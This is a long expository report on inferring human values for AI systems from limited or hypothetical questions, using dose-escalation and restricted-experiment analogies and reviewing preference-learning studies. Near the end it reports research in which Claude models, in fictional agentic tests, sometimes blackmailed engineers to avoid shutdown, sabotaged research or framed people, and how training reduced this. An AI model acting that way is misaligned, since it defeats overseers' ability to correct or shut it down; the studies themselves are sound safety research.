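Dose escalation enlarges the set of permitted doses as evidence of safety arrives. In the widely used 3-plus-3 design, doctors give three patients a low dose. If none of them has a serious reaction, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors move up only if none of these has a serious reaction. They stop escalating if two or more patients at a dose have serious reactions. A dose that causes serious reactions in a third of patients passes this test 43 percent of the time.

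O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call the standard design "memoryless". They argue that designs using all past data need fewer patients and treat more of them near the maximum tolerated dose. One such design, the continual reassessment method, gives each patient the current average estimate of that dose. Escalation with overdose control is more cautious and limits the probability that the dose is too high. If the estimate is 100 mg with a standard deviation of 20 mg, the continual reassessment method would give the next patient 100 mg, while escalation with overdose control would give 87 mg if doctors accept a 25 percent chance of an overdose.

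Some doctors raise the accepted chance of an overdose during the trial, from a low starting value to 50 percent. Bartroff and Lai found that this can occasionally increase the dose immediately after a patient has had a toxic reaction, because the looser limit raises the dose more than the reaction lowers it. They prevent this by adding a rule that the dose never rises after a toxic reaction. They also propose choosing each dose to minimize the current patient's expected loss plus λ times the expected loss of a later patient, whose doctors will know how the current patient reacted. A larger λ puts more weight on learning.

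The permitted set can also shrink. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, recommends dropping a dose when there is a more than 95 percent chance that its toxicity rate is above the target, and stopping the trial if the lowest dose meets this condition. Suppose the target is 30 percent and, before the trial, the doctors consider all toxicity rates equally likely. If all of the first three patients on a dose have toxic reactions, the probability is 99 percent, so the doctors drop the dose. If only two of the three do, the probability is 92 percent, so they keep it for now.

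Dose escalation is imprecise. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials* (Xu, Zhang and Mu, 2022) reports that current designs pick the right dose 30 to 80 percent of the time with 30 patients, depending on the conditions.

### When only some combinations are allowed

Engineers often vary several settings at once. Suppose they want to know how temperature, pressure and stirring speed affect the yield of a chemical reactor. Each setting can be low (−1) or high (+1), which gives eight combinations, and their model is a sum:

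yield = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × pressure + b₃ × speed

If all three settings are high at once, the reactor may burst, so the engineers forbid that combination. They lose no precision, because these four permitted runs are as informative as all eight:

| Run | Temperature | Pressure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | High | High | Low |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | High | High |

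For any two settings, each of the four possible pairs of levels appears exactly once, so their effects can be estimated separately. If the measurement errors have variance 1, the variance of each estimated effect after n runs is 1/n, the same as if the n runs were spread over all eight combinations.

Freise, Holling and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal designs for two-level main effects models on a restricted design region*, work out when this is possible. They consider K two-level settings, of which at least L and at most U may be high in any run, and prove that the restriction costs nothing exactly when

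(K − 2L)(2U − K) ≥ K

For the reactor, K is 3, L is 0 and U is 2, so the left side is 3 × 1 = 3 and the condition just holds. Other restrictions on the same reactor are less fortunate:

| Number of high settings allowed | Permitted combinations | D-efficiency | n × variance of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 0 or 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 2 |
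| Exactly 2 | 3 | 0 | Infinite |

Allowing zero or one high setting leaves four combinations, as many as the efficient design uses, but estimating each effect with the same precision takes twice as many runs. An engineer who changes one thing at a time would run these four combinations. If exactly two settings must be high, the effects are not identifiable, because adding the same amount to all three effects and subtracting it from b₀ changes no result. That combined change is an unlearnable direction.

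The restriction is harmless only if the effects simply add up. In the four-run design, speed is high exactly when temperature and pressure differ, so if temperature and pressure interact, the engineers can't separate their interaction from the effect of speed. They can solve this by running all seven permitted combinations equally often, but the restriction then raises the variance of each estimated effect to 1.75/n.

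*Optimal designs for K-factor two-level models with first-order interactions* (Freise and Schwabe, 2018) studies interactions between factors when the same limit applies to the number of high settings and the number of low settings. With three factors, each set high or low, ruling out all-high and all-low leaves six combinations for seven unknowns, so some unknowns can't be identified.

The assumption matters most for predicting the forbidden combination. If effects add up, the four-run design predicts the yield with all three settings high as precisely as it predicts any permitted run, with a variance of 4/n. If pairs of settings can interact, the seven permitted combinations predict it with a variance of 49/n, compared with 7/n if the engineers could run all eight. If all three settings can also interact together, the permitted runs provide no information about that effect. The engineers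 forbade the combination because they feared an effect that occurs only when all three settings are high, and the additive model assumes no such effect exists.

### How far the results apply to values

Restricting doses usually makes estimates less precise but leaves everything identifiable. The toxicity curve has only two unknowns, so data from unlimited patients at any two different doses would reveal all of it, including the toxicity of doses that nobody has taken. The delivery robot's second district, with its hedges, is similar. In the original district, as in the reactor with exactly two high settings, more data of the same kind don't fill the gap. An ordinary dose-finding trial has no such gap.

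Extrapolation to untested doses relies on the assumed curve. A logistic curve with β = 1 and a probit curve, another common choice based on the normal distribution, can both give a toxicity of 3 percent at one dose and 20 percent at a higher one. They would be almost impossible to tell apart in a trial restricted to that range. Yet the dose that is toxic to half of patients would be 4 times the 20 percent dose under the logistic curve and 5.4 times under the probit curve. Doctors can accept this uncertainty because they know that toxicity rises with the dose, and they can test the next dose before relying on the curve. People's values have no agreed curve. An owner who would trade a little privacy for ten minutes might not give up all privacy for any amount of time, and answers about small intrusions wouldn't reveal this.

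Escalation also requires options that can be put in order. If 40 mg is too toxic, 80 mg is too, and if 40 mg is safe, doctors have some reason to try 50 mg. Questions about values don't fall on a single scale. Questions about filming a house and injuring a pedestrian differ in kind, so experience with the first doesn't show whether asking the second would be acceptable or whether people could judge it.

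Another difference is that doctors can usually measure a toxic reaction, whereas an answer about values depends on what the person noticed and believed. Even in medicine, the measurements can leave out something important. Yang and Yuan (2024), in *Dual-criterion Dose Finding Designs Based on Dose-Limiting Toxicity and Tolerability*, point out that many targeted cancer drugs rarely cause the severe reactions that standard dose escalation counts. But patients take these drugs over many cycles, and milder side effects can accumulate. A trial that counts only severe reactions could raise the dose to a level that patients can't tolerate for long. Designers who leave out a value dimension have the same problem, but they are less likely to notice it than trial designers are, because patients are likely to complain about side effects even if nobody asks.

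The factorial experiments are a closer match, since they have several named dimensions. Freise and colleagues were designing test questions for people, where each question combines several rules. Questions with too few rules are too easy and those with too many are too hard, so the researchers considered limiting each question to between two and four of the six rules. This limit lowers efficiency by only about 1 percent. If people can judge trips that differ from an ordinary one in at most two ways, the designers might likewise lose little by never asking about trips that differ in three. But they would be assuming that the effects of different values simply add together, which is most doubtful when several values are at stake at once.

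Some of the practice still applies despite these differences. Designers can state each constraint exactly, including whether it protects every individual or only limits a total. They can also report the design's efficiency relative to an unrestricted design for each value dimension. For privacy in the original district, that relative efficiency is zero. The designers should report this as a gap in what they can learn, not as a need for more answers.

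They can also widen the question set in stages if they can order the stages and check each one. For example, they could show viewers recordings of one minute, then ten minutes, then an hour, each with a planted event such as the camera turning towards a bedroom. If nearly all viewers notice the event, they would move to longer recordings. If they are 95 percent certain that more than 30 percent of viewers miss it, they would drop that length, as MD Anderson drops a dose. This would test whether people can evaluate longer recordings, but it would not make an unrealizable scenario realizable.

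## Adding hypothetical and simulated scenarios

Designers can describe a trip to an owner and ask whether it would be welcome, whereas doctors can't find out whether a dose is toxic by describing it to a patient. Designers can also ask about harmful trips this way without causing harm. The robot's district has no street that saves ten minutes and passes no homes, but designers can describe one. A question about it adds the row (1, 0, 0) to the district's matrix and raises the rank from 2 to 3, so the weights on time and privacy become identifiable.

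Hypothetical and simulated scenarios work only if people understand them and judge them as they would judge real situations. Robotics researchers have mostly studied how to produce such scenarios, while psychologists have studied whether people's answers match what they do.

### Synthesizing behaviour with ReQueST

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use the trolley problem to illustrate why unusual questions are needed. A runaway train will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it to another track. One person would divert it whenever that means fewer people are hit, and another would never divert it towards anyone. They agree if either track is empty or if the other track has more people on it. Only a case where the other track has at least one person, but fewer than the train's current track, can distinguish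 them, and such cases are rare in ordinary experience.

Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), searches for such cases automatically:

1. Record an agent moving around, for instance at random, and train a model of the environment on the recordings. The model gives a probability for any trajectory, including ones that nobody has recorded.
2. Search for four kinds of trajectory: those on which several reward models disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything a person has already labelled.
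3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward models on all the labels and return to step 2, until the person is satisfied with what the models treat as good and bad.
5. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to predict where its actions lead and the reward models to choose among them.

The trajectories with the highest predicted reward expose the reward models' mistakes before the agent can act on them. In one task, early demonstrations led up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward models wrongly extrapolated that going past the goal was even better. The search therefore proposed positions in the far corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral.

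The search in step 2 maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J(τ) measures how useful a question about trajectory τ would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose an ordinary trajectory has a usefulness of 0.7 and a log-probability of −2, while a strange one has 0.9 and −12. With λ at 0.01, their scores are 0.68 and 0.78, so the person sees the strange one. Raising λ to 0.1 changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.3, so the person sees the ordinary one instead.

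Reddy and colleagues tested whether this teaches an agent about dangers it has never met. An agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. In training it started far from the trap, and in the test it started close to it. They compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about trajectories the agent had actually followed in training:

| | ReQueST | Questions about real trajectories only |
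|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states recognized as unsafe | 100% | 0% |
| Test runs that ended in the trap | 0% | 75% |

The result shows how much an unreachable scenario can add, but the conditions were very favourable. The questions showed the agent jumping from its starting corner to any point in the square, although it could move only a hundredth of the square's width in one step. A person might wonder what such a jump means, but the user here was a program that labelled each step only by where it ended. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the environment model for this task by hand. When they tested the agent from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

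### Later versions with human judges

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with people. Its agent collected apples on a platform with no walls, where it could fall off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform by remote control, and their recordings trained a simulator that predicted video images. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips from the simulator and drawing a curve for each clip to rate how good every moment was.

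The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent ate all three but fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to. Across platforms of different sizes, the new method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors' steering mistakes caused all its falls during training. The agent was about as safe when the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall.

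This is good evidence that people can judge clips from a learned simulator, but weaker evidence that the method can reveal their values. The contractors were following instructions when they drew high rewards near an apple and negative ones near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method relies to some extent on near misses. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no intermediate state between a safe grip and a broken cup. People who see only near misses can show that they dislike the edge, but not how many apples they would give up to prevent a fall.

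*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor in which a person creates the scenarios by driving a car inside a learned simulator for a few minutes, free to crash it. A user then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. In experiments with real users, this method took much less computing than the alternatives, and the stated reasons could make the final agent considerably safer, though this sometimes reduced its performance.

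Designers have to decide how much a stated reason counts. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, as a sensible example, recording a choice made for safety as a probability of 1 and any other choice as 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, 0.75 corresponds to a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, while a probability of 1 pushes the fitted difference up without limit. The user therefore reveals that safety mattered, but the designers' numbers determine how much it outweighs everything else. To learn that trade-off, designers still need questions in which a safer trip is worse in some other way.

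### Informative questions and believable ones

Searching for the most informative question often leads to an absurd one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki et al., 2021) gives an example from a driving simulator, where the question with the highest information gain was a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and one that left the road and drove backwards. The answer would give some information about how people weigh collisions against staying in lane, but nobody chooses between such drives in practice.

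They therefore changed how they generated questions. Their method selected two plausible but very different sets of weights from those that still fitted a person's answers. It computed the best drive under each set, and the person compared the two drives, so every option was something that a driver with coherent aims might do.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 of these questions, followed by 75 test questions. For 14 of them, adding a feature learned from their answers improved predictions of the test choices by 2 to 21 percent over the hand-written features alone. The study did not compare these answers with answers to the more unusual questions, so it can't show how much the restriction helped. The restriction didn't remove all the odd behaviour. One participant chose cars driving backwards so often that the best drive under the fitted weights began in reverse.

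The restriction can also make a value unlearnable. Suppose the robot's designers are sure that the owner dislikes damaged parcels, and they allow only routes that are best under some plausible weights. Careless driving in the district saves no time, so it is never best. Both questions that involve damage disappear, leaving only (1, 0, 1), and the rank falls from 2 to 1. This does no harm in a district where careful driving takes no extra time, but it matters if the robot moves to a place where driving faster saves time and breaks parcels.

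Many robotics methods use a weaker filter, admitting any trajectory that obeys the system's dynamics. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) both use this filter. In the 2024 paper, a question consists of two sequences of actions and a shared starting state, which lets people compare the resulting trajectories. The dynamics determine everything after the starting state and actions are chosen. Physically possible behaviour can still be senseless, as the car that kept crashing shows, and the filter still rules out questions about behaviour that the environment makes impossible.

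Tung and colleagues vary the imagined environment but keep behaviour sensible, and their study with 25 people shows why this is useful. A competing method also varied the environment but used random routes that didn't have to reach the destination. In simulations of a delivery task, this method performed competitively because its routes were so varied. With the study's participants, however, the rewards learned from random routes had a median correlation of 0.57 with the assigned rewards, compared with 0.78 for sensible routes. Participants also found random routes harder to compare, giving them a median ease rating of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for sensible routes.

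For the robot's district, the options are:

| What designers allow | Example | What they can't ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of features | Saving ten minutes past no homes | Nothing on the list of features |
| Anything that obeys the dynamics | Circling a block and filming one home five times | The missing street |
| Routes that are best under plausible weights | The short cut or staying put | The missing street and careless driving |
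| Best routes in an imagined environment | A short cut on a new street with no homes | Careless driving, unless it gains something there |

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* takes the first option. Language models propose a few features and a likely range for each, and a program draws values from these ranges without checking whether any real trajectory could combine them. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The program considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to be easier to judge, and asks about the most uncertain pair. Because each feature varies independently, the questions leave no unlearnable direction among the listed features.

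In tests on lockdown rules, insulin doses and traffic, the method needed about as many comparisons as learning from real trajectories, or fewer. It also worked when a language model made the comparisons based on a written description of the goals. In one insulin task, the learned reward function's ranking of real trajectories correlated 0.85 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. In one traffic task, the method did worse than having a language model write the reward function directly.

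No people answered these questions. In the tests with simulated preferences, the researchers fitted a formula to the correct ranking of real trajectories, then used that formula to judge the imagined ones. The formula gave the simulated judge values even for impossible combinations. The researchers say it remains open whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that may not be physically possible.

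### Whether imagined choices match real ones

Psychologists have tested this by making a moral dilemma real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put students in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. The 192 students who made this choice had earlier judged ten imaginary dilemmas in which sacrificing someone would save others. Another 83 students only read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do.

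Students who imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as those who faced it. The earlier judgments also did not predict who would press the real button. But according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, students who had favoured saving the greater number in the imaginary dilemmas pressed the button faster, with less doubt and discomfort.

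The first finding matters more than the second to designers who want to ask hypothetical questions, because it comes from comparing hypothetical and real versions of the same choice. The second comes from comparing judgments about sacrificing people with a decision about shocking mice, and a person may well treat the two differently. No student answered both the hypothetical and real versions of the mouse question, so the study can't show how well a person's hypothetical answer predicts their real one.

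The study drew several published replies. Plunkett (2019) agrees that hypothetical judgments can't replace real decisions but disputes the analysis. Colman, Gold and Pulford object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the study was not the first comparison of its kind.

A larger experiment with human targets gave more favourable results. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or to shock a third person instead. The shocks were real, and the people at risk were working with the researchers. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. Imagined choices therefore probably have some value as evidence, although predictions about any one person could still be quite wrong.

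The participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third of them switched, mainly to spread the harm more evenly. The number of people at risk was the same both times, so the switches suggest that who has already suffered is a missing feature. A hypothetical dilemma that ends after one decision can't reveal that people care about this.

When people's imagined and real choices differ, designers still have to decide which to use. Bostyn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *What we say and what we do*, in which people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. Someone who took the money might still want an AI system to follow their hypothetical answer. In other cases the real choice is better informed, because people discover what an outcome is like only when they face it. Designers can show people both answers and ask which one the system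 should act on.

### When imagined costs feel smaller

Surveys about money have a similar problem, which economists call hypothetical bias. People may say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when asked for the money. The survey about birds in oil ponds, for example, asked what people would pay but collected no money.

For learning weights, the bias's average size matters less than whether it affects all values equally. Suppose imagining a trip doubles all the owner's weights, from (3, −2, −1) to (6, −4, −2). Trips would keep the same ranking, so a robot that used the doubled weights would behave correctly. But suppose designers learn the weight on time from real trips and the weight on privacy from imagined ones, and so use 3 for time and −2 for privacy. A trip that saves ten minutes and films two homes would appear to be worth 3 − 4 = −1, when it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to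 the owner, so the robot would refuse a trip the owner wants.

Designers can avoid this mistake by asking about both sides of a trade-off in the same form, but this doesn't help if the bias differs between values. An owner may find it easy to imagine being filmed but hard to imagine the tedium of waiting another ten minutes, and the answers would then give privacy too much weight relative to time.

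### How implausible combinations change an average

Survey researchers often study several features at once with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compares profiles, such as two job applicants, with randomly chosen features. Researchers then estimate the average effect of changing one feature across all combinations of the others. If features interact, this average depends on which combinations the experiment includes.

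Suppose the owner can excuse a filmed home if the trip saves time, but strongly objects to filming for no reason:

| Trip | Value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Saves no time, films no homes | 0 |
| Saves ten minutes, films no homes | 3 |
| Saves ten minutes, films one home | 2 |
| Saves no time, films one home | −4 |

Designers who leave out the last trip as implausible would estimate weights of 3 for time and −1 for each filmed home. If they include all four trips equally often, the average effects become 4.5 and −2.5. A trip that saves ten minutes and passes two homes has a true value of 1 if the owner minds the second home as much as the first. The first pair of weights gives this value, but the second gives 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so a robot using it would stay at the depot.

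The owner's answer about the last trip is honest, but averaging it with answers about trips the robot will actually make causes the mistake. Designers could give each combination a share that matches how often the robot will meet it, which requires knowing where the robot will work. They could instead add a column for the interaction between time and filming. The unusual trip would then show how much the owner objects to pointless filming without distorting the weights for ordinary trips.

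The same caution applies to written dilemmas that force a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness. A language model can write thousands of them, including combinations missing from existing feedback data. But a dilemma's setting can change people's answers. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar context while keeping its structure. People's judgments of the standard version had depended on the decision-maker's role, and this effect reversed in the familiar version. Designers should therefore write each trade-off in several settings before treating the answers as evidence about the values themselves.

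Real events can provide some of these settings. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that people found dilemmas based on historic events more plausible and less absurd than trolley problems. They also spent longer on the historic dilemmas and took them more seriously. This suggests more careful answers, but people who take a question seriously can still mispredict their own behaviour.

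### Checking imagined answers against real ones

Designers can combine these lessons into a procedure:

1. *Change one feature at a time.* Describe two trips that are alike except that one saves ten minutes. Then ask about trade-offs between two features, and add combinations of three or more only to test for interactions.
2. *Check comprehension before asking for a preference.* Have the owner say in their own words what happens on each trip and what else they are assuming. An owner who supposes that a street without houses runs through a playground is answering a different question.
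3. *Repeat some questions in real form.* Choose ones that are safe to stage, mix up the order, and leave enough time between the two forms that the owner doesn't simply repeat an earlier answer.
4. *Compare the answers feature by feature.* Look for a common change of scale first, and then for features that depart from it.

Suppose the owner chooses the real short cut 88 percent of the time but the imagined one only 73 percent. Designers would need about 110 answers to each form of the question to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. They might have to pool answers from several owners, which would test for a bias the owners share but could hide differences between them.

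The 73 percent corresponds to a utility difference of 1 instead of 2. If imagined careless driving also has half its real effect (−1 instead of −2), a single change of scale explains both results. The designers could then reasonably double the utility difference inferred from imagined choices about the missing street too. If the owner chooses that street 82 percent of the time, the imagined difference is 1.5, and doubling it gives a corrected weight on time of 3.

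The comparison is less conclusive if careless driving has the same effect in both forms. If the owner chooses the imagined street without homes 95 percent of the time, the imagined weight on time is 3. The imagined short cut is worth 1, so the imagined weight on privacy is −2. The real short cut is worth 2, so the owner's real weights on time and privacy could be 3 and −1 if imagining exaggerates the dislike of filming, or 4 and −2 if it understates the value of time. No real trip in the district can show which pair is right, because real questions can't check the imagined answers along the direction that they leave unlearnable.

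Designers can still rule out a lot using imagined answers. The real weights on time and privacy add up to 2, so if the owner liked being filmed, the real weight on time would be below 2, and the imagined answer of 3 would overstate it by more than half. If the designers have measured this bias for other features and never found it to be that large, they have good reason to conclude that the owner dislikes being filmed, though they don't know how much.

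## Relying on generalization beyond the questions asked

When designers rule out an owner who enjoys being filmed, they use what they already know about people to fill a gap in the answers. A language model might do the same for almost any gap. Its training text includes privacy laws, quarrels between neighbours and complaints about cameras, so it could plausibly work out that the owner dislikes filming even if every street in the district has homes. Many reward functions fit the answers, but a learner doesn't pick among them at random. If it already represents most of what people value, a few answers may be enough to select the right one. Limits on questions would then matter much less than the earlier sections suggest.

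### What a learned prior adds

This argument rests on an assumption about the learner's prior, meaning how plausible each reward function is to it before it sees any answers. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the answers on the odds between two reward functions, A and B:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the answers under A)/(probability of the answers under B)

In the district, the weights (3, −2, −1) and (1, −2, 1) give every answer the same probability, so the fraction is 1. If the first set of weights starts out 99 times as plausible as the second, it is still 99 times as plausible after a million answers. The identification results still hold, because they concern only what can be learned from the answers alone.

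Answers can still help indirectly. Suppose a model has learned from text that the weight on ten minutes saved is about 3 for most owners, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It has little information about privacy, so it estimates that weight at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Once the district's answers show that the two weights add up to 2, the estimate for privacy becomes −0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.49. The probability that the owner dislikes being filmed rises from 50 to 97 percent, even though no question separated privacy from time.

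The same calculation can also go wrong without warning. If the model had started with a weight of 1 on time, its estimate for privacy would have been +0.94, with the same confidence and equally good predictions for every street in the district. Rewards in unfamiliar environments also still depend on the learner's built-in tendencies, as Skalse and colleagues point out. The objection is that these tendencies are mostly good in a model trained on human writing.

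Generalizations beyond the questions asked are probably more accurate for some people than for others, because a prior learned from text mainly describes people in general. If one owner in twenty likes to appear on camera, a robot that relies on the prior will misjudge that owner, and answers from the district can't show which owner it is. Current reward models have trouble with unusual preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 of them could correctly rank replies for users with different preferences. The best model picked the right reply only 49.27 percent of the time.

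The prior may also be based on little evidence in situations that nobody has faced. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* argues that people's preferences are well grounded only in standard situations, and that their full reward function has to be constructed from partial ones. In its example, a person says they really want money and, when asked, says they are sure. They have not considered being rich but despised, with nothing to buy. In such cases there may be no existing preference for the prior to match.

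In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between trusting what Claude 3 Opus would want after idealized reflection and what a median human would, he would find it a close call, though he remains very worried about future systems. This is an informed judgement about the models as a whole, and it doesn't show how well they generalize from a limited set of answers.

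### Why simplicity is not enough

A useful prior has to contain something specific to people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a general preference for simple explanations won't do. They imagine a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation. It tries to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is their term for whatever turns a person's wishes into actions, mistakes included. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, these pairs all explain the delivery robot owner's choices:

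| Reward function | Planner | What a robot with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (3, −2, −1) | Usually picks the better option | Serve the owner |
| Weights (−3, 2, 1) | Usually picks the worse option | Waste time, damage parcels and film homes |
| 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the owner, mistakes included |
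| 0 for everything | Acts like this owner whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |

The first two rows match on every choice in every environment, so neither more questions nor new environments can distinguish them. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one Amin and Singh removed by changing the environment. Without any assumption about the planner, anything a system does has a loss of at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

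Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the first two rows are about equally simple. The last two are among the simplest explanations available. A program that contains a reward function and a planner can compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so the shortest program that describes the behaviour is hardly longer than the shortest one that describes any pair explaining it. The last two rows add little to that description.

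A realistic explanation probably needs much more, because it has to include the details of human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture with qualitative support. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs also assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

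People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about what those wishes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions, and hope that a few of these plus enough data will be enough to infer what people want. The Bradley-Terry rule already includes one, since it assumes that people don't usually pick the worse option. Researchers can base other assumptions on experiments. They can assign people a goal and record how their answers depart from it, as Merker and colleagues did. They can then assume that people make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

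A language model can learn from text in which people explain their own behaviour. For example, someone who writes that they regret a purchase is distinguishing what they want from what they did by mistake. Writing is itself behaviour, though, so learning values from it still requires assuming that people mostly mean what they write. This mild assumption is enough to rule out the reversed reward function, but it helps less with biases that people don't notice. For instance, text may not show whether people who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000 really value the two outcomes equally.

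### Training on reasons and training on cases

Language model developers rely on generalization whenever they train a model to behave well, because they can't train it on every situation. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the data meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless consisted of chats without tools. In fictional dilemmas where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

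Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in the safety training. They think the model fell back on its original training text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This complicates the argument from learned priors, because human writing describes both what people value and how fictional AIs behave. A model may therefore represent people's values and still act like an AI in a story.

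They then compared several training sets for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | 30 million | About 3% |
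| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI resists temptation in every training transcript for the second and third rows, so most of the improvement from the second row to the third comes from how it explains itself. Training sets with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These data resemble the test much less, but they worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures.

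Reasons may not fully explain the result. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, and without this step the rate was 19 percent, so the quality of the explanations seems to matter a great deal.

A reason can also carry information that a choice doesn't. An owner who picks the short cut in the district helps designers estimate the total weight on time and privacy. If the owner adds that they did so in spite of the camera, the designers also learn that the weight on privacy is negative, which no choice between the district's routes could show. The success of training on reasons is therefore weak evidence that training on choices alone will generalize. The reasons in this study were also based on a constitution, so they expressed values that the developer had already written down.

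*MetaLint* (2025) reports a similar effect in checking computer code. A model was trained to find violations of easy coding rules, with the relevant rule stated in each example, and this training carried over to harder rules. Another model trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with only a general instruction to find quality problems, scored zero on the harder rules. The scoring was strict about the kind of problem found, which may exaggerate the difference.

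OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and why they reject the alternative. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

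On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst. In most tests that used conversations, these two copies did about equally well. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. Documents that include reasons are therefore not always enough. Kutasov and colleagues, however, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent with documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

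Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This statement comes from a research agenda, not a new experiment. But Anthropic made it seven months after publishing Kutasov and colleagues' successes, so those successes don't seem to have settled, even within the company, whether alignment training generalizes well.

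### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

Reward models provide a more direct test because they learn from the kind of comparisons this report is about. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others in the same broad category. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the preferred reply in three datasets about helpfulness. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

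| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model did better than guessing on every dataset, so some of what it learned carried over. But the drop in performance was sometimes large. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by 11 points, about half the margin of the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all the datasets and models in the study, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points.

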